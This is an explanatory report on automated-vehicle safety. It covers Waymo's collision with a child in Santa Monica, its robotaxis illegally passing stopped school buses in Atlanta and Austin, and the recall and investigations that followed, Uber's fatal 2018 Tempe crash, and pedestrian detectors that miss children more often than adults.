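Koopman's standard of a careful and competent driver also appears in British law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court must consider the circumstances such a driver should have been aware of, which would surely include the presence of children outside a school at half past eight.

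UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses nearly the same words more narrowly. Its model of a competent and careful driver, used for cases such as another vehicle cutting in, allows 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking begins. Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed times like these for ignoring how quickly a situation develops. At 17 mph a car travels almost 9 metres in 1.15 seconds, so this driver would have hit the girl without braking. The regulation was never meant for a street outside a school, but it shows that "careful and competent" can describe either how quickly a driver reacts to danger or how the driver approaches it.

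Neither set of rules applies in California. The closest equivalent in this case is NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution", which resembles the broader British test.

### Would slowing down cost too much?

Some commentators thought Waymo was being held to an unfair standard. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* argued that a human would probably have hit the child too and that 17 mph was already well below the limit. It asked what more the car should have done, and whether it should honk every 20 feet. Many people do drive faster than 17 mph past schools, and the robotaxi did much better than they would have, but this shows only that it was better than a common kind of driver. Nobody in this exchange had measured how fast people drive past that queue at drop-off, which would be the most useful thing to know.

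Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), written by a supporter of automated driving, goes further into the problem. It accepts that Waymo's claim is almost certainly true and sympathises with Koopman's standard, which it compares to what we expect of bus and taxi drivers. Then it sets out what could go wrong with it:

- Two good professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and we usually decide what was reasonable only after something has happened. Software needs the answer beforehand. If every crash counts as proof that the car should have been slower, no robotaxi can ever be cleared.
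- Companies may respond by avoiding complicated streets altogether, and people may learn to take advantage of cars that always give way.
- A stricter standard could delay robotaxis, leaving more of the driving to humans who may be drunk, tired or distracted.

The worry about hindsight is serious in general but applies little here, because Changing Lanes itself concludes that any experienced driver would have recognised the signs of danger at this school before the girl appeared. It proposes fixed requirements for extra caution in places that regulators can specify in advance, such as school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as a fault.

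The time lost by slowing down also depends on where the car has to do it. Driving 200 metres past a school takes 11 seconds longer at 12 mph than at 17 mph. If the car drove at 12 mph past every row of parked cars in a city, each mile would take five minutes, compared with under two and a half at 25 mph. That delay is a good reason not to require 12 mph everywhere, but a weak argument against it outside a school for half an hour in the morning.

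### A model that can anticipate

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Reference Driver, a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo calls it a benchmark for a "careful, competent" human and says that, unlike many models of last-second reactions, it can show how a driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. NIEON does not model this anticipation.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that repeatedly predicts many ways the next few seconds could unfold. It scores its current plan against preferences that include keeping up its speed, staying in its lane, avoiding harsh braking, keeping a safe margin and not crashing. When the plan scores badly, surprise builds up, as in NIEON. Once the surprise crosses a threshold, the driver searches for a better plan.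 Unlike NIEON, which reacts only once, it can search again if the new plan also turns out badly.

The team tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it, without further tuning, on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of volunteers in a simulator, and it crashed in many of the situations where they crashed. This is good evidence that the model behaves like a human driver, but weaker evidence that it behaves like a careful one, because the volunteers were not chosen for their caution.

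One of their experiments is closely relevant to the Santa Monica collision. The simulated driver normally assumes that other people will follow the rules until it detects signs that they won't. When the team removed this assumption, the driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash at the intersection, but it became unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic. Similarly, the simulated driver may well pass a school queue at 17 mph if it is set to assume that children stay in their cars until the cars reach the kerb, but it should slow down if it is set to assume that some of them will run across. Somebody has to decide which assumption a careful driver would make at drop-off time, because the model can't determine that.

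The model is not ready to be applied to this crash. Each of its three test situations involved only one other vehicle. Schumann and colleagues say it still needs a better account of how drivers perceive something moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. They also say that its reasoning about several road users hidden behind obstacles needs more work, although an earlier version handled driving past a blocked view.

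Waymo does not appear to have published a Reference Driver result for the Santa Monica crash. It has a stake in how the model develops, since it employed four of the seven researchers and, according to the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), paid for part of the work at Delft. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could extend the model to pedestrians and apply it to the crash. They would need data on the girl's movements and the car's speed in the last few seconds before impact, which Waymo has not made public.

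## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

A school bus driver signals a stop by switching on flashing red lights and extending a stop sign on an arm from the driver's side. The law then requires other drivers to wait whether or not a child is in sight, so they don't have to estimate how likely a child is to run out. Blad (2026) notes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state applies this rule to traffic in both directions on a two-lane road with no median, though the rules vary for wider and divided roads.

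The Atlanta and Austin school districts together counted more than 30 incidents in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses between May 2025 and January 2026. The cars hit nobody. Waymo has said that one cause was a conflict between two rules about giving way.

### The Atlanta video

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator on board approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street, facing the bus's right side. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended. The crossing control arm is a bar on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them.

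The Waymo stopped at first. Then it steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and turned left again to drive down the full length of the other side. It passed the crossing arm close to students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm.

This description comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. NHTSA was relying on a single media report, but it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

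Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses from May to 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The newspaper obtained video of all six. In at least three, a Waymo crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. In the others, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued.

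### Why the cars drove on

Waymo gave its explanation in December 2025, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that a manufacturer files to declare a defect. It had designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. That is sensible when, say, a city bus needs to get past on a narrow street. The same software also had to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. On Waymo's account, the two rules came into conflict like this:

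1. The car met a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slowed or stopped for it.
2. While the car was yielding, the software predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do.
3. From those predictions, it concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. It gave more weight to clearing the way than to waiting, so the car moved off.
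5. The car passed the bus while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The rule about priority vehicles predated the problem. Waymo traced the change to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which altered how the system predicts other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software had presumably always ranked the two rules wrongly, but this did no harm until the new predictions caused it to classify the car as blocking a bus it should have waited for.

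The cars seem to have recognized the buses, since they slowed and identified them as vehicles that might have priority, but they wrongly predicted what the buses would do next. A school bus with its stop arm out stays stopped, so a car that waits for it does not delay it.

The explanation fits the September video fairly well, because the Waymo had stopped near the front corner of the bus, where it could plausibly have seemed to be in the way. Waymo's first known case of the defect also dates from 22 September, but it may have been a different encounter. The car in that case slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. Waymo also says it found the case through its own monitoring.

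The videos of cars crossing a double yellow line are harder to explain this way. If a car was behind the bus, it can't have been blocking the bus, though it might have been blocking something else. It may instead have treated the bus as a parked vehicle and driven around it.

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's schools, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A car can leave a stop sign once the way is clear, but it has to wait at a school bus until the driver withdraws the sign. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points to the same difference and says he would expect a system trained end to end by machine learning to get this kind of thing wrong.

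The two failures would look the same to a bystander. Waymo's account is probably right for the cases it covers, because Waymo has the cars' internal records and the critics do not. But Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, and no outside body has confirmed the account. Waymo also does not claim that the account explains every time its cars passed a stopped school bus.

### The fix of November 2025

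In October 2025, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing stopped school buses. They found that the software prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus, and they wrote a change to correct this. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release the change before the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, along with other improvements to how its cars behave around buses, which it did not describe.

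Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall took no cars off the road.

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. Waymo does not explain in the report why it kept using the August release during that time, even though the earlier software apparently did not have the problem. Going back to the earlier software may have meant losing other safety improvements.

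Waymo stressed that the sensors and collision avoidance were fully working when the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a bus can hide a child walking around the front, and the car would then depend on a late reaction, as one did in Santa Monica.

Vishay Nihalani, a director of product management operations at Waymo, told ABC News that in the Austin cases "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars must also follow the rules, according to Good Morning America.

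### Austin asks Waymo to stop at school hours

Austin's school district found many of its cases because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. It had recorded 19 Waymos passing stopped buses by the time its lawyers wrote to the company on 20 November 2025. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) dates the clips between 19 August, the first day of classes, and 14 November.

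Austin ISD's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The car then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where every other vehicle had stopped.

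The district concluded too early that the five violations proved the update did not work. Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, and all 19 clips are from before then, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. Waymo was at least partly responsible for the misunderstanding if the district read the company's letter correctly.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. According to Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it repeated that it would not suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes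 were sufficient.

In an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped or would stop service at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo had some reason to refuse in November, since it had finished the update three days before the letter and the district was asking it to give up more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. The refusal became harder to defend as new cases came in. The district reported a 20th case, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). On 19 December, a Waymo drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. Austin repeated its request in January, and by the end of that month Atlanta's schools had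 made the same request.

Koopman suggested that, short of a shutdown, Waymo could put safety drivers back in its cars or use the apps that track school buses to route its cars around them. As far as he knew, Waymo had done neither.

Waymo and the district ran a test together in early December. The district lent seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars to the district's parking lot for four hours. Waymo told an Austin television station that they had collected data on light patterns, which suggests that the company was also worried about whether its cars could recognize the buses' lights. According to Hafezizadeh, there were two or three more violations after the test.

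### The remote agent's answer

The best-documented violation had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane, no divider and a 35 mph speed limit.

An empty Waymo was coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane. It was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened next from video evidence:

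- Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
- The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- A fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
- The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them were other people's cars. There was no crash.

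The Waymo was right to stop at first, unlike the four drivers who passed the bus before it did. But it remained unsure about the bus, even though the flashing lights and stop arms should have left no doubt. This weakness in recognition became a violation when the human gave the car the wrong answer.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". The question covers both whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so an agent who thought either was false would answer "No". Flashing lights may also look dark at a given moment in a video feed, and an agent who had just watched four cars drive past might assume they were allowed to. These are guesses, and the images the agent saw would help test them.

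The remote agent answered a factual question but did not tell the car to go. The software determined the car's response to that answer. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote agent's advice, but this one did not, even though it had already stopped for the bus.

A more cautious design could have required a second opinion, or kept the car waiting until the bus moved off or folded in its stop arms. One person's answer seems a weak basis for moving, because a wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly.

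The November fix would not have prevented this even if it had worked perfectly, because it dealt with the ranking of two rules. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for deciding that a car may proceed, and to provide video of any remote assistance in each incident.

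The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. It covers this case and the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

### Making sense of the counts

Counts of these incidents have differed since late 2025, mostly because they cover different dates and organisations counted different things.

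| What was counted | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations filmed in Austin | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD, Hoodline |
| Violations in Austin | School year to mid-January 2026 | 24 | School Transportation News |
| Violations in Austin | School year to late January 2026 | 23 | Blad |
| Violations in Atlanta | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
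| Violations in Atlanta | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 | Blad |
| Citations that Waymo linked to the defect | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 | NHTSA |

The two later Austin totals differ by one, and neither source gives a reason. In November 2026, Claims Journal still gave the year-old totals of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

By mid-November 2025, the two districts had recorded 25 violations, and Waymo had linked 12 citations to its defect. Some of the gap may exist because a violation on video doesn't always lead to a citation that reaches the company. Atlanta police, however, issued notices for all six of their cases, each with a $1,000 fine.

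Timing may account for more of the gap. The faulty release went into wide use in mid-September, but Atlanta's count starts in May and Austin's in August. The priority-vehicle defect, as Waymo describes it, can't have caused a violation before the August release. If any of the 25 violations happened before that release, there was a second problem before the recall, and the recall report does not cover it.

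Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update. In the eight weeks from 17 November to mid-January there were four or five more, or about 0.6 a week. The update may well have helped, but the numbers are small and part of the drop is due to the school holidays.

### Compared with human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. A national association of school transport directors estimates from surveys that American drivers do it 42 million times a year (Blad). In Georgia, some 9,000 drivers do it each day, according to a state highway safety office figure that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) cited in asking whether Waymo was being treated fairly. The Austin school district now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed the cameras.

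In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Koopman roughly estimated that it was much worse, perhaps by a factor of ten. Neither published a calculation with the statement.

Whether Waymo's cars did worse than the average driver in Austin depends on their share of the traffic that met school buses. If the 7,000 violations were spread evenly over the school year, about 3,500 fell in the first half. Waymo had 24 in that time, or roughly 0.7% of the total, so its cars did worse than average only if they made up less than 0.7% of that traffic. For Koopman's factor of ten to be right, they would have to have been about one vehicle in 1,500.

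Nobody has published that share. Robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars do, but a fleet in its first year or so is a small part of a large city's traffic. The share was probably below 0.7%, so Peña's claim is doubtful for Austin that autumn. It could still be true for the months since then or for the whole country.

Peña also said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. One or two known violations a week would then be a failure rate of around one in a thousand or lower. But the encounters may include moving buses, and the known violations come mostly from places that look for them. Koopman thinks Austin's cases were found mainly because of its cameras, which many districts lack. Los Angeles schools told Blad that they had no documented incidents, though some may have gone unrecorded.

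In December, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number would help most, but neither the agency nor the company appears to have published it.

Koopman also argues that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo's total is spread over a fleet that drives as much as a great many people. But it has some merit, because every car runs the same software, and one release gave most of Waymo's fleet the same fault within a few weeks. Human drivers are ticketed individually, and according to Koopman, only 2% of those caught in Austin reoffend.

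### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened RQ26006, a recall query on whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) puts that at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

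NHTSA's reason was that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found that the agency had kept the total confidential in its filing, which gave only one figure, eight citations from the Austin district.

The school districts counted 25 violations before 17 November and seven or eight between then and the end of January, so most of the violations they counted came before the fix. If NHTSA included all 25, it must know of at least 26 later ones for those to be the majority. It may have learned of them from Waymo, which had to report every incident it was aware of, whether or not it led to a citation. Or NHTSA may have counted only some of the early violations.

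The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if a clear majority of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving some two million miles a week. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the autumn of 2026, the period after the update includes around 35 weeks of school, and the fleet had passed four million miles a week by February. The fleet would then have driven at least five times as many term-time miles after the update as it did with the faulty release. The rate per mile could have fallen by three quarters and most of the incidents would still have come after the update. That would be a real improvement, though well short of what Waymo had told Austin to expect.

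Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This doesn't contradict NHTSA, which was counting incidents, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person catches it and the police follow up. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. But in the autumn of 2025, Austin's cameras recorded more than one Waymo a week passing a stopped school bus. If the cameras were still running in the spring and the following autumn, several months without a citation there would suggest that the cars had improved.

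NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. If the cars were still moving off to avoid blocking a bus, the fix failed to stop the behavior it was meant to correct. If they misread the lights or acted on a wrong answer from a remote agent, the fix may have worked, but the recall was too narrow.

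## The pedestrian killed in Tempe in 2018 and the problem of classification

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, according to KPBS (2019). Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and there were no passengers.

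The crash provides little direct evidence about today's robotaxis, because the car ran a 2018 development version of the software and Uber later changed the parts that failed. It is still useful because the investigation is complete and the investigators had the car's logs, which show how the software classified Herzberg at each moment. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list last updated in April 2026, includes no other completed case in which a car hit a pedestrian.

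### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking across the road from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted movement |
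|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
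| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until it hit her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. The label kept changing, possibly because a person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side, looks partly like a person and partly like a bicycle.

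A wrong label need not have been fatal. It did more damage that the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions each time the label changed. The software needed at least two positions to work out a direction, so it treated a newly labelled object as stationary. If the label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had a short track again and combined it with a "goal", the usual aim of that kind of object. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. The prediction therefore alternated between an object standing in the next lane and one travelling along it, neither of which would have crossed the car's path.

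Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked about 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds. Her first and last positions would have made her direction obvious, but the software was no longer using the first position.

The car still had time to stop when the label first changed to "bicycle". Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs just under 140 feet to stop. Based on the logged speeds, the Volvo was about 160 feet from the point of impact. These distances are estimates rather than NTSB figures, but they suggest that the software could have stopped the car without an emergency manoeuvre if it had kept her tracking history.

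### The delay before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in its path and the plan no longer worked.

Uber's software treated this as an emergency because avoiding the collision would have taken harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. It therefore began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over sooner. It did not warn the driver when this period began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently and unnecessarily.

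When the second was up, the software checked whether the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. It could not, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Most of its slowing before the impact was for a planned right turn at the next junction.

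Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before it hit her. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Full braking with no delay might therefore have just saved her, and would at least have made the impact far slower.

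The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car missed her in 17 of them because braking gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's working range for pedestrians. Even so, Volvo's system would probably have done much better than Uber's.

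### No allowance for jaywalking

The NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still have predicted a midblock crossing from the speed and direction of someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label or tracked her continuously.

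Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to teach safety drivers to scan for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Yet Uber had not designed its software to account for them. Relying on the drivers instead might have been a reasonable stopgap if the company had made sure they were watching.

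The street layout was also confusing. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, but signs told people not to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

### The safety driver and Uber's supervision

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, just before the car first detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

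The car's operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the automated driving system, but according to the tablet's records she had not touched it at that time. In a police test at the same hour as the crash, an officer driving the car could see a person in dark clothing at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The officer knew where to look and was driving at 5 mph, but even at 45 mph a car takes almost ten seconds to travel 637 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

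The National Transportation Safety Board described the safety driver's inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Watching for a rare failure is hard for anyone, so the company's supervision of its drivers mattered.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After a new tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person. This let Uber run more cars, but it also meant there was no colleague in the car who might have noticed the operator using a phone.

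Uber could have caught the problem by reviewing its own video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. But it rarely checked the video, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department.

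### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its drivers ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all of this to an "inadequate safety culture".
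- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB dealt with misclassification outside that statement, in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations. Separating the two makes sense for a test car, because developers expect experimental software to fail and employ somebody to catch the failures. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the same software error would come much closer to being the whole cause.

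Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked even if it could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on.

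Keeping an object's earlier positions was probably the most important of the software changes, because it makes a wrong label much less dangerous. If an object is moving steadily across the road, the car has reason to slow down even without knowing what it is. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since Uber already knew exactly what had gone wrong.

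### Do detectors still miss children?

Nothing published about the Santa Monica crash suggests that Waymo's software mislabelled the girl. Most public evidence about recognition comes from academic detectors, and it concerns their failure to find a person at all, which is a more basic failure than the one in Tempe.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), which was motivated partly by the Uber crash, found that the leading detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a larger study of newer detectors, found an average gap of about 20 percentage points, but the gap varied widely between detectors and conditions.

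| Detector or condition | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Faster RCNN, one of the two best | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| PRNet, the worst | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average in daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

Better detectors missed fewer children, but they still missed children at a higher rate than adults. Faster RCNN missed about one adult in 20 and one child in four. PRNet missed far more of both, but its miss rate for children was a much smaller multiple of its rate for adults. Improving a detector's overall score may therefore help children less than it appears to.

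The researchers think size is part of the reason. Children occupy fewer pixels, and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. If size is the main reason, the problem should ease as the car gets closer, because even a small child fills a good part of the image at the distance where a slow car has to brake. A faster car has to detect the child from further away.

The study labelled 19,524 adults but only 591 children, across four datasets from Europe and the United States. The night-time dataset contained just 68 children, so the night figures are rough. The gap remained when the team removed up to 80% of the adults, but this test cannot make up for having so few children. The study also excluded anyone who was substantially hidden. These detectors would probably do worse outside a school, where parked cars hide children.

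Khoshkdahan and colleagues (2025) studied many more pedestrians but had no age labels, so their study cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. It does show how much the miss rate depends on the confidence score that a designer requires before a detection counts as a person. Raising that threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the share of people missed from 5.6% to 10.8% for the best detector and from 34.1% to 60.6% for another. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed people, much the same trade-off that Uber made when it delayed braking. The 2026 paper *LTV-YOLO*, which proposes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, still describes partial occlusion as a critical failure in real streets.

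### From research detectors to robotaxis

All of these detectors used camera images, whereas Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared detectors on the nuScenes dataset. The lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than the camera-based ones, and distance reduced their performance less. They were better at finding people who were moving than people standing or sitting, which helps with a child running into the road but less with one waiting at the kerb.

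Lidar is better at detecting a person than at telling whether that person is a child or an adult, because a small child reflects few laser points. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, since revised with 2026 comparisons) combined lidar with cameras and scored children and adults separately. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in a class with fewer false alarms. A widely used lidar detector scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. With the team's improvements, including a strong camera detector, the scores rose to 89.2 and 32.1.

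The improved system did not necessarily miss two thirds of the children, because a child it detects but labels an adult also counts as an error. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confuse rare classes with the most common similar class, which for children is adults. They rightly consider this much better than missing the child. But it could still matter on a school street, because a car that classifies a child as an adult will predict adult behaviour and may leave too little room.

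The improved system scored 37.0 for children within 30 metres and 1.5 for those further away, compared with 90.2 and 63.9 for adults. To slow down early when children are nearby, a car would often have to recognise them from more than 30 metres away.

The usual nuScenes test combines children and adults into one "pedestrian" class, mostly adults, so its results don't show the gap between them. Waymo's public research dataset has labels for only three common classes, so outsiders can't use it to measure the gap either. Waymo's cars have more sensors than most research systems, far more training data, and many chances each second to correct a missed detection. They very probably miss fewer children than any detector described here, but nobody outside the company can say how many they miss.

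Adding sensors would not by itself prevent another crash like the one in Tempe. Uber's car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected Herzberg in plenty of time. Testing a detector on separate images measures whether it finds a person in each one, but not whether a car keeps that person's tracking history when the label changes.

### The Autoware test

A simulation study from October 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, is more relevant to the second half of the Tempe failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use, on 14 kinds of driving task, and it passed six.

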